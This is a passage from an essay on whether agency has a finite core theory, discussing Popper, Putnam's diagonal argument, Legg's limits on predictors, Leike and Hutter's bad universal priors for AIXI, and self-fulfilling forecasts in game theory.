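Two of the marks, convergence and survival, are also too broad to keep the core finite by themselves. Minds that do statistics would probably converge on the theory of exponential families, and none of them would have a reason to unlearn something so useful. The same is true of every other useful theorem, so we need the remaining mark, that core elements determine a mind's ultimate effects.

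In an essay published under the name tsvibt (2023), Benson-Tilsen had already asked what determines a mind's effects, and argued that we have to answer this before we can create minds that have large effects of our choosing. Wyeth doubts that the question has a clean answer in general, comparing it to asking what determines the development of an embryo or the history of an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen considers these poor comparisons, because an embryo is fairly easy to knock off course and won't correct itself, whereas a mind can, to a large degree, aim itself at a result.

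If he is right about that, a mind's goals do much to determine its effects, and its statistics mostly affect how well it succeeds. Goals differ between minds, as Benson-Tilsen allows when he says that minds converge on some elements by choice. A theory could still be universal by taking goals as an input, as expected utility theory takes utilities. But an agent that rewrites its methods might rewrite its goals too, and we can't tell from the marks whether it will. The marks are criteria for what would qualify as core, and they don't show that anything meets them.

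### Predicting the result without the steps

If an agent's goals are stable, it may be possible to predict what it will achieve without following its discoveries. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict Kasparov's next move against a weaker grandmaster. His best guess is whatever move he himself thinks is best, and he would guess the same for either player. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, which is a real prediction because a draw or a loss would refute it.

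When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict which way he will turn at any junction. You can predict this without knowing where the journey starts, but you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough, and knows the city.

At least one kind of informative prediction becomes more reliable as an agent discovers more, which directly challenges the third premise of the absorption argument. Suppose Kasparov has prepared an opening that nobody has seen before. Anyone trying to predict his moves would have to learn it, but anyone predicting his win can ignore it, and the new opening makes the win more likely. The same applies to an agent that improves its methods of discovery while keeping its goal.

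This kind of prediction is limited, though. If both players are inventing new openings, the result may depend on what each one finds. If an agent is trying to prove a conjecture by Friday, we can't tell whether it will succeed without knowing whether it is able to find a proof in that time, which is most of what we wanted to find out. And if an agent changes its goals as it improves, we lose the basis for the prediction.

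These predictions also cover only the results the agent is aiming for. The passenger doesn't know the car's route and so can't predict how much fuel it will burn. Someone who cares about an agent's side effects needs to know something about its methods, and so does someone who wants to build a chess player as good as Kasparov.

### The comparison with biology

Yudkowsky mentions natural selection as a similar case, since nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism. Wyeth's comparison between agency and life is useful here because biology seems to have a small core and open-ended content. Living things have been acquiring new mechanisms for billions of years, and no biologist will ever complete a catalogue of them. But biologists don't revise the principle of natural selection each time they describe a new species. The principle has only a few parts: organisms vary, their offspring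 inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others.

The core has even survived changes in how life acquires new mechanisms. In a species that reproduces only by copying, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals stay in separate lines of descent. Sexual reproduction can bring them together in one offspring. Evolving sexual reproduction is roughly like an agent improving its method of discovery, and natural selection operates with or without it, though biologists had to add a good deal of theory to explain how selection works in sexual populations.

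How encouraging this is depends on how much such a small core explains. Benson-Tilsen, who said that biologists in 1900 lacked fundamental concepts, guesses that biologists in 2026 still do. He thinks they need the concept of "characters", for example, which pick out what makes a hand the same part in different species. Wyeth raises a similar doubt about his own judgement. Lamarck's explanation of how species adapt to their environments was false but on the right track, and Wyeth wonders whether his own standards would have led him to mistake it for a well-developed theory. He suspects that our understanding of agency is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, but says he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure.

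If Benson-Tilsen is right, the core of biology is still growing, and today's biologists can't tell whether it will stop. That doesn't establish the strong reading, because a core that has grown for two centuries may still be finite. But it does mean that a small early core, such as natural selection or expected utility, is weak evidence about how big the finished core would be.

Biology also differs from agency in a way that favours Wyeth. Natural selection has produced a huge variety of organisms, but as far as we know, only one species has worked out the theory of natural selection and used it. Agents can discover theories about agents and act differently as a result, so biology is a poor guide to what happens when the subjects of a theory know it.

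### Popper on future knowledge

An argument by the philosopher Karl Popper seems to support the fourth premise. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The crucial step is that if we could state today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. Popper thought this applied to any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine, that tried to predict its own future results.

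A theory that listed everything agents would ever discover would run into the same problem, because its authors would have to make all the discoveries first. This is a good argument for the weak reading. (There is a related mathematical result, that for any computable predictor someone can construct a sequence that defeats it.)

Popper's argument doesn't establish the strong reading, because it limits only what people can predict about discoveries they haven't made themselves. A teacher who knows about alternation can confidently predict that a bright pupil will notice it within a few minutes. Similarly, a theorist who knows more than an agent can often predict what the agent will find. Even when nobody knows what the next discovery will be, we can predict that someone will make one. Astronomers who point a more powerful telescope at the sky can expect to find new asteroids, though they can't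 give the positions in advance.

Popper said his argument didn't rule out every social prediction. Economists could still test a theory by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. A core theory of agency could work the same way. We could use it to predict what an agent will do given what the agent knows and wants, but we would have to find out separately what the agent knows.

The argument is strongest for agents that improve their own methods of discovery. Such an agent can't fully specify its next method before finding it, and neither can its designers once it is ahead of them. The designers could still make predictions of Yudkowsky's kind if they knew the agent's goals.

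### The claim that agency is beyond formalisation

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go much further than Wyeth, arguing that no algorithm can completely capture the agency of living things and that no limited being can completely formalise it.

Jaeger and colleagues start from a distinction between small and large worlds. A chess program operates in a small world, where someone has already specified the possible positions and moves. An organism lives in a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and nobody has listed what might matter. Before it can solve a problem, it has to pick out the relevant features, which they call "relevance realization". Which features are relevant depends on the organism as well as on its surroundings. A single-celled paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but at the paramecium's size water is like a thick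 syrup that it has to drill through, while the porpoise hardly notices the thickness and has to deal with the flow.

They give several reasons why an algorithm couldn't do all of this.

- Nobody can write down in advance the set of features that might turn out to be relevant, and there may be infinitely many.
- Relevant features have no essential property in common, any more than fit organisms do.
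- Nobody can work out from first principles how the relevant features of a new situation relate to one another.
- Deciding where to search is itself a search problem, which needs its own search space, and so on without end.

They compare their conclusion with Gödel's incompleteness theorems and with a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen held that no algorithmic model can completely capture a system whose working parts all produce one another, as the parts of a cell do.

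If Jaeger and colleagues are right, the absorption argument becomes much stronger. We could give a short theory of the guesser because we could say in advance what kinds of pattern it would test. Hutter also fixed AIXI's class of hypotheses in advance by limiting it to computable ones. Jaeger and colleagues hold that there is no such class for an organism, because what it does keeps changing what is possible next.

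The endless regress looks like the strongest reason Jaeger and colleagues give, but it would apply to bacteria too. They say that a bacterium can tell good from bad because of habits that evolved through trial and error over countless generations. It swims towards sugar without first having to decide where to search. If an inherited habit can end the regress for a bacterium, a programmer or a training process could presumably end it for a machine. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the machine's frame then comes from outside and its goals are not its own. That may be so, but where a system's goals come from is a separate question from whether anyone can write down how it picks out what is relevant.

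The lack of a list of relevant features, or of a property they all share, is less of an obstacle than it seems. Nobody listed the guesser's patterns, and they have little in common beyond the rule that finds them. Jaeger and colleagues would point out that the rule fixes a space of patterns in advance, but that space can be very large. AIXI's contains every computable pattern. A relevant feature would fall outside it only if no program could represent that feature, and Jaeger and colleagues don't give an example of one.

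I think the comparison with Gödel favours the weak reading. He proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. Mathematicians still have a theory of arithmetic, with axioms that fit on a page and prove infinitely many theorems. Jaeger and colleagues call their own argument an incompleteness argument, and they accept that algorithms can approximate what organisms do. They don't say how good the approximation could be, or name a behaviour that every simulation would miss. *Frontiers in Psychology* fairly categorised the paper as "Hypothesis and Theory".

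*Closing the Loop* (2024) agrees with Jaeger and colleagues that algorithms can't fully capture relevance realisation, but argues that they consider only conventional computers and Turing machines and overlook unconventional kinds of computation. It classifies the way organisms maintain themselves and anticipate events as hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond the power of any Turing machine. This lets the paper keep calling these processes computation, but nobody has demonstrated a physical device that can perform hypercomputation.

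A more useful response is to try to build the general theory. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) start from a formal model of the cell that Jaeger and colleagues also use, and add that a cell's parts decay and need rebuilding at different speeds. They distinguish four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that hold it together, and goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It is an agent if it also anticipates what may happen and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. It is open-ended if it can rebuild the variables, measurements, means of action and norms that define its future survival.

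That last definition stays the same whatever the system rebuilds, so a core theory could contain it. It is still only a proposal. López-Díaz and Gershenson say biologists would have to test whether a particular organism fits one of their diagrams, and the definition doesn't predict what an open-ended system will become. But they treat open-endedness as a stronger condition than agency, so a system can be an agent without being open-ended. If they are right, the absorption argument applies in full only to agents that can rebuild their own possibilities, and a theory of simpler agents could in principle be finished.

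## Mathematical limits on a universal predictor

Mathematicians have proved a good deal about prediction, though nobody has a mathematical theory of everything that agents might discover. An agent that chooses by expected utility has to predict the results of its actions, so limits on prediction also limit such agents. In the simplest version of the problem, a predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. A universal predictor would eventually do well on every sequence with a pattern, meaning one that some computer program can generate.

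In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computer program can be a universal predictor. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam took Carnap's project to be a plan for a "universal learning machine", as Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

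### A sequence that defeats Laplace's rule

Putnam's method is easiest to follow on a simple predictor such as Laplace's rule, which gives the probability that the next bit is a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). After eight 1s in ten bits, this is 9/12, or 0.75. We can build a sequence that the rule predicts badly by always choosing the bit with the lower probability, or a 1 when the two are equal.

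| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 under Laplace's rule | Bit we supply |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

This gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but the rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. It predicts this sequence worse than someone who learns nothing and treats every bit as a fair coin toss. The rule gives the first ten bits together a probability of 1 in 2,772, compared with 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin.

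Laplace's rule fails here because it counts bits and ignores their order, but a predictor that looks for patterns can fail too. The guesser described earlier checks its history for a repeating block after every hundred bits. When no block fits, it guesses the more common bit so far, or 0 on a tie. If we always supply the opposite of its guess, the first hundred bits are 1010 and so on. The guesser then finds the block 10 and uses it until its next check, so the next hundred bits are 0101 and so on. At that check no block fits the whole history, so the guesser returns to counting and the bits return to 1010. No repeating block will ever fit again, because the pattern reversed after the first hundred bits, and the guesser gets every bit wrong forever. The sequence is still very simple, with fifty 10s, then fifty 01s, then 10 repeated forever.

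The same method works against any predictor that is a computer program. Another program can run the predictor, read its probabilities and output the less likely bit. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. So no computable predictor can eventually detect every computable pattern.

Carnap replied by restricting the patterns to laws of "finite span", in which the chance of each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. The sequence 1010 fits such a law, but Putnam's example, in which red things occupy the prime-numbered positions in a sequence, does not. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could establish this hypothesis if it were true, so an adequate account of those methods had to allow for it. Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously. His restriction may be reasonable for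 physics, but a predictor limited to such laws is no longer universal.

Putnam believed that scientists already had a method that escaped his argument. They keep a list of the hypotheses that people have proposed, and predict with the first one that fits all the data. If the truth is a computable hypothesis and somebody eventually proposes it, scientists will settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that whether this method escapes the argument depends entirely on where the proposals come from. If a program supplies them, then the program and the method together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If they come from some incomputable source, such as a mysterious power of human intuition, Carnap can ask to use that source too.

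Putnam's scientists are better described as having an architecture, or a recipe for building predictors, a description Sterkenburg takes from the philosopher Kevin Kelly and his co-authors. An architecture can be universal even though no predictor built from it is, in the sense that for every computable pattern, some computable version of the architecture will learn it. Sterkenburg points out that Bayesian prediction is also universal in this sense, because a Bayesian can learn any computable pattern that she includes among her hypotheses and gives some initial weight.

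Putnam's proof has limited implications for a theory of agency. It rules out a single program that learns everything, but a theory of how Bayesian predictors learn isn't a predictor, so nobody can refute it by constructing a sequence that a predictor fails to learn. The proof itself belongs in a general theory of predictors, since it holds for all of them. Such a theory would still be limited, because we would need to know a particular Bayesian's hypotheses to say what she will learn, and Putnam's result implies that no computable list of hypotheses is complete.

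### How the Solomonoff prior escapes

The Solomonoff prior does give weight to every computable hypothesis. If a 10-bit program generates the sequence 101010..., the prior gives a probability of at least 1/1024 to the first n bits, however large n is. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit in turn, so it would fall below 1/1024 if more than ten of them were 1/2 or less. A predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior therefore gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times, whereas Laplace's rule does so at every step.

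This predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's proof it can't be computable. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains where the computation fails. No general procedure can tell which programs will go on producing output forever and which will get stuck. The mathematician Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, therefore included all of them. A computer can approximate the probability of a string of bits by running more and more programs for longer and longer. It adds the weight of each program whose output begins with that string, so the total can only rise.

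A prediction, however, is one such total divided by another: the probability of the history followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the history alone. As both totals rise, the ratio can go up or down. Like AIXI's choices, the predictions are only limit-computable, meaning the estimates settle eventually, but in general nobody can tell when. Someone who wants to supply the less likely bit therefore can't be sure which it is.

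Sterkenburg doesn't think this rescues the idea of a universal method. To make an actual prediction, someone has to stop the computer and use its current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. Allowing every method whose estimates eventually settle doesn't help, because for each of these methods there is a sequence of the same kind that defeats it. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem recurs however far we loosen the requirement.

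Many researchers accept this and treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that every computable predictor is an approximation of it, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on computation. Calling a system an approximation of the ideal is therefore uninformative until the machine is specified. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run. Anyone who relies on computable approximations therefore can't dismiss the choice of machine on the grounds that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run.

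Solomonoff's work offers some encouragement for a theory of agency, because it shows that a theory can be short, precise and rich in theorems even though no machine can carry out what it describes. It gives less support than people often suppose to the idea that good predictors prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg argues that the predictor is reliable because its prior includes every computable hypothesis, and that the proof of reliability doesn't need a preference for simplicity. Other priors that include every computable hypothesis would also become reliable eventually, though the number of early mistakes might be very different.

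### Powerful predictors have to be complicated

If no program can learn every computable pattern, a designer might settle for one that learns all the fairly simple patterns. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complicated such a program would have to be. He measured both sequences and predictors by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for each. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes.

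Simple predictors can learn some complicated sequences. A program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s, because it makes no mistakes after the first million bits. But Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of $n$ bits or fewer must itself be at least $n$ bits long, give or take a constant that depends on the programming language.

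The proof uses Putnam's construction and counts the bits in the program it produces. Suppose a predictor is $k$ bits long, and a routine that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess takes another 100 bits. Together they form a program of $k + 100$ bits that generates a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. If the predictor learns every sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits can generate, this sequence can't be one of them, so $k + 100$ must be more than 1,000 and the predictor must be longer than 900 bits.

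Legg also showed that predictors only slightly longer than this minimum exist. His recipe needs one number, $h$, the count of programs of up to $n$ bits that go on producing output forever. At each step, the predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and waits until $h$ of them have produced enough output. It then picks one that matches the data so far and copies its next bit. Once there is enough data to tell the $h$ sequences apart, it makes no more mistakes. The rest of the recipe is short, but $h$ takes about $n$ bits to write down, and no general procedure can compute it.

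Legg concluded that there are no elegant and highly general "constructive" theories of prediction, meaning theories that amount to a description of a prediction algorithm. He could therefore still call Solomonoff's theory elegant. His conclusion is correct for constructive theories, but a theory of agency doesn't have to be constructive. Legg's own recipe, with $h$ left unspecified, is a short theory of an infinite family of powerful predictors. It describes what each predictor can learn, even though we couldn't build the more powerful ones.

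Gödel's incompleteness theorem becomes relevant when we try to prove that a particular program is a powerful predictor. Suppose a formal system of mathematics proves nothing false. We can write a program that searches the system's proofs in order for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. If the program finds such a proof, it prints the predictor and stops.

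The search program has to contain the rules of the formal system and the number $n$. Even a million takes only 20 bits to write in binary, so for large $n$ the program is much shorter than $n$ bits. If it ever stopped, it would be a short description of the predictor it printed, but Legg had already proved that a predictor this powerful has no short description. So the search never stops, and the system can't prove that any particular program is a predictor this powerful, even though such predictors exist. This argument follows Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's theorem. Legg estimated that for reasonable formal systems the limit starts to apply when $n$ is around 1,000.

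Legg inferred that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extended this to agents that learn from reward, because they have to predict which actions will bring it. This limits a theory of how to build agents more than a theory that describes them, since Legg proved that powerful predictors exist and how long their programs must be, and these results cover all such predictors at once.

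The theorem also depends on sequences that are very slow to compute. Legg found that a single simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. For the hundredth bit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. Perhaps nothing in nature is slower than this, in which case a simple predictor could learn every computable pattern we will ever meet. But the predictor would need even more time than the slow programs it has to run, so no real agent could use it. If we limit the predictor's time as well, Legg's original argument applies again, because a sequence that reverses each of the predictor's guesses is only slightly harder to compute than the guesses themselves, and the predictor will fail to learn it.

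So bounded agents face a version of the theorem. It makes part of the informal argument from discovery precise, which is that no finite predictor has everything it needs to learn every pattern. It doesn't show that powerful predictors share no principles.

### Eight sequences and no free lunch

Putnam and Legg fault a predictor if it never learns even one relevant sequence. We might care more about how well a predictor does on average. The "no free lunch" results in machine learning concern such averages, and three-bit sequences are enough to show the idea.

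Suppose two predictors, the repeater and the switcher, both guess 0 for the first bit. After that, the repeater guesses that each bit will be the same as the previous bit, and the switcher guesses that it will differ. There are eight possible three-bit sequences.

| Sequence | Correct guesses by the repeater | Correct guesses by the switcher |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 |
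| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each rule gets 12 of its 24 guesses right, and so would any other rule. Half of the sequences that match the bits seen so far continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so either guess is right for half of them.

This result depends on giving all eight sequences equal weight, so it doesn't prove that learning is impossible. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides every bit, in which case there is nothing to learn from the past. If 000 and 111 come up twice as often as the others, the repeater gets 17 of 30 guesses right and the switcher gets 13. The Solomonoff prior also gives sequences unequal weights, so the result doesn't apply to it.

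Sterkenburg draws the general lesson that every learning algorithm has an inductive bias, a set of built-in assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. He adds that the exact results depend on how one defines the learning problem and success, and that weak enough definitions can allow free lunches. He advises designers to work out what bias their algorithm has and what kinds of data it suits.

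The no-free-lunch theorem therefore counts against a theory of agency that ranks ways of learning without reference to the agent's world, but not against one that matches ways of learning to worlds. For example, "Repeaters do better than switchers where equal bits come in runs" is true in every context because it includes the condition under which it holds. A universal theory could consist of such claims, but we can't tell from the theorem whether a short list of them would cover all the cases we care about.

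### Bad priors for AIXI

An odd choice of universal machine does limited damage to a predictor. If programs need seven more bits on a new machine, the 10-bit program for 1010 becomes a 17-bit program, and the guarantee weakens from at most ten poor predictions to at most seventeen. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no similar limit holds for AIXI, which uses the same kind of prior to choose actions.

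Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. The prior gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but that the first departure leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The ordinary hypotheses share the rest of the weight.

Suppose the hell hypothesis has a probability of 99 per cent, and the value of a future ranges from 0 for no reward to 1 for the most possible. If pressing left forever is worth 0.1, AIXI presses left, because pressing right is worth at most 0.01 even if it would earn full reward under the ordinary hypotheses. AIXI never discovers its error, because as long as it presses left, the hell hypothesis and the ordinary ones predict the same observations, and the probability stays at 99 per cent. AIXI will try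 the right button only if the expected value of pressing left falls to about 0.01 or lower.

A predictor doesn't get trapped in this way because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so the data count against a bad hypothesis. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly but may never learn what it would have gained by acting differently.

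A dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict worse than someone tossing a coin. Suppose AIXI gets a reward for each bit it guesses correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then follows that policy. But if it cares only about the next reward, the threat of hell has no effect and it predicts well. The machine behind such a prior can be fairly close to a normal one. For a threshold of 0.01, a program written for the normal machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the other.

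Another example, the "indifference prior", works on an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. With two possible actions, each program begins with a string of bits, one for each cycle of AIXI's life, and a 1 swaps the two actions for that cycle. Every string has the same weight, so each action has an even chance of being swapped. All policies then have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, includes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

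Leike and Hutter then re-examined the senses in which people had called AIXI optimal. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, but only if the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI. If the measure uses a different machine, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get close to the lowest possible score. An agent that does nothing can also get close to the highest possible score if the machine is chosen to suit it.

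Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival beats a given policy in some environment, there must be a history after which the two act differently. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and none if it takes the rival's, so the rival does worse there.

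Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, although it might still serve as a gold standard for AI. They agree that the machines in their examples are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural" with which to exclude them. An attempt to derive weights for machines from how briefly they can simulate one another failed because no stable set of weights exists. Another proposal accepts only machines with a short translation to and from some reference machine, but someone then has to choose the reference machine.

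Cole Wyeth suspects that giving AIXI a long record of interactions before it starts to act could overcome a bad prior. This would work against the dogma about the left button, because a single example of pressing right and later getting a reward would refute it. But it wouldn't work against a prior in which pressing right leads to hell only once the record has ended.

These results are more troubling for a theory of agency than Putnam's or Legg's, because AIXI already has unlimited computation and still doesn't give a single account of how an ideal agent acts. Leike and Hutter proved that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the uniquely best one under some universal prior. Saying that an agent behaves like AIXI therefore tells us nothing until we specify the prior, just as calling it an expected utility maximiser tells us nothing if we may choose its utilities afterwards.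 A theory can take the prior as an input, as it takes utilities, and Leike and Hutter's theorems help to show what different priors imply. But anyone who uses AIXI to predict what a very capable agent would do has to show that the prediction holds for every reasonable prior, or defend a particular one.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to AIXI's failure to explore enough. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than would be best under its prior. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Thompson sampling helps. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Some agents of this kind are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment they eventually do about as well as an agent in their position could, whatever their prior.

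Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated. Such an agent has to keep trying actions in case they turn out well, and sooner or later one of them does irreversible harm. Catt and his co-authors proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a human mentor and asks for help less and less often. It isn't asymptotically optimal, but in experiments on a small grid with traps it outperformed agents that were.

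Leike and Hutter note that an agent that follows its prior does learn to act optimally in some simple environments where it can always recover from a mistake, provided it looks far enough ahead. But an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't know whether its mistakes will be reversible, and it can't always test this safely.

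## Theories that hold when the agents know them

Publishing a prediction about people may make it false, or make it true when it otherwise wouldn't have been. Social scientists have discussed this problem since at least 1948, when Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. It raises the question of whether a theory of agency can still be true of agents who have read it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

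Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of a town will come to a festival. Some people will come whatever it prints, and others are more likely to come if they expect a crowd. If the paper forecasts a turnout of p, the actual turnout is 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0.5 is too low, because 0.55 of the town comes, and a forecast of 0.8 is too high, because only 0.7 comes. But a forecast of 0.6 leads to a turnout of exactly 0.6, so the paper can print a correct forecast even though its forecasts affect the turnout.

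Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their model as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and p is the outcome that follows. A correct forecast is a fixed point of R, meaning a value that R leaves unchanged. At least one exists if the outcome stays within bounds and R is continuous (a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump).

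The proof is short when the forecast is a single share. If the forecast is 0, the actual share can't be lower, and if the forecast is 1, the actual share can't be higher. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the actual share minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less. This difference can't jump, so it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

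Continuity matters when people do the opposite of what they are told they will do. Suppose a forecaster tells a contrarian how likely he is to go to the festival. He stays at home if the forecast is above 50 per cent and goes if it is below. A forecast of 70 per cent is wrong because he is certain to stay at home on hearing it, and every other forecast above or below 50 per cent is wrong for the same kind of reason. The probability that he goes jumps from 100 per cent to zero as the forecast passes 50 per cent, so there is no fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct once he has heard it, unless he tosses a coin on hearing exactly 50 per cent.

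A forecast of a crowd's turnout can be nearly right even if nobody decides by flipping a coin. If a thousand contrarians each change their minds at a different forecast, turnout changes by only one person at a time, so some forecast will be right to within one person.

Finding a correct forecast is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. If the townspeople respond half as strongly, and turnout is 0.3 + 0.25p, the correct forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

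Later results depend on what counts as correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that, in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) claims that accurate forecasts are always possible and can be computed efficiently, however they influence events. It draws on a standard called outcome indistinguishability, under which forecasts are accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecast probabilities. A forecaster could meet this standard and still be unable to say whether a particular person will come.

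There can also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", as in a bank run. If depositors believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money, everyone does, but a forecast that nobody will would also be correct if they believed it. He finds that when almost everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster couldn't have made a correct private one. So if a theory is true of people who believe it, that is weak evidence that it was true of them before they heard it.

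### Rational players who can't predict each other

A theory of agency also has to cover agents who forecast one another. The standard proposal in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A player who learns that everyone else is following the equilibrium has no reason to depart from it, so publishing a prediction that everyone will follow it doesn't make the prediction false.

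In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. Neither can safely settle on heads or tails, and the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. As with the contrarian, only a forecast of 50 per cent for heads can be correct.

This doesn't explain how the players would come to play the equilibrium. They might work out each other's choices by reasoning. *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore 1988) considers rational players as computing machines. If machines A and B each simulate the other before choosing, A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on, so neither finishes. No program, however clever, could predict every opponent, because an opponent could use Putnam's method of running the predictor and doing the opposite.

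No machine can be perfectly rational, even when it has no opponent. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* describes an agent that is paid more for a correct answer than a wrong one to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a given program will ever stop. A perfectly rational agent would always answer correctly, but no program can do that for every program it might be given.

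Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, describe a similar difficulty for finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed amount of memory. For every strategy that an automaton can play, another automaton can play a best response, but finding that response may take a more powerful machine. They say that the decision problem isn't "closed". A theory of agents who reason about each other needs to be closed, because if its agents need abilities from outside the theory to respond well to each other, the theorist has to keep adding stronger agents.

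The other possibility is that players learn by watching each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who know the payoffs and repeat the same game forever eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if they meet two conditions. Each player has to choose the best response to her beliefs, and those beliefs have to give at least a little probability to the strategies the others are really using. Kalai and Lehrer called this second condition a grain of truth.

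*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of how easily this condition fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they repeat the game, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until she herself defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so both players can have a grain of truth.

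Now suppose each player also considers tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best response is then no longer among the policies they consider. This is a small version of the argument from discovery, since adding one policy gives the agents a reason to use another that the theory leaves out.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proved that in some games no choice of beliefs can solve the problem. The paper begins with matching pennies played for a dollar. Each player knows what the other wants and can predict that the other will show heads half the time.

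Foster and Young then change the prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke. If A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

If A predicts that B will show tails, he will certainly show tails himself. But if B is a good predictor, she will expect this and show heads, so A's prediction will be wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them has to randomise, and a rational player randomises only if her two options are worth exactly the same to her.

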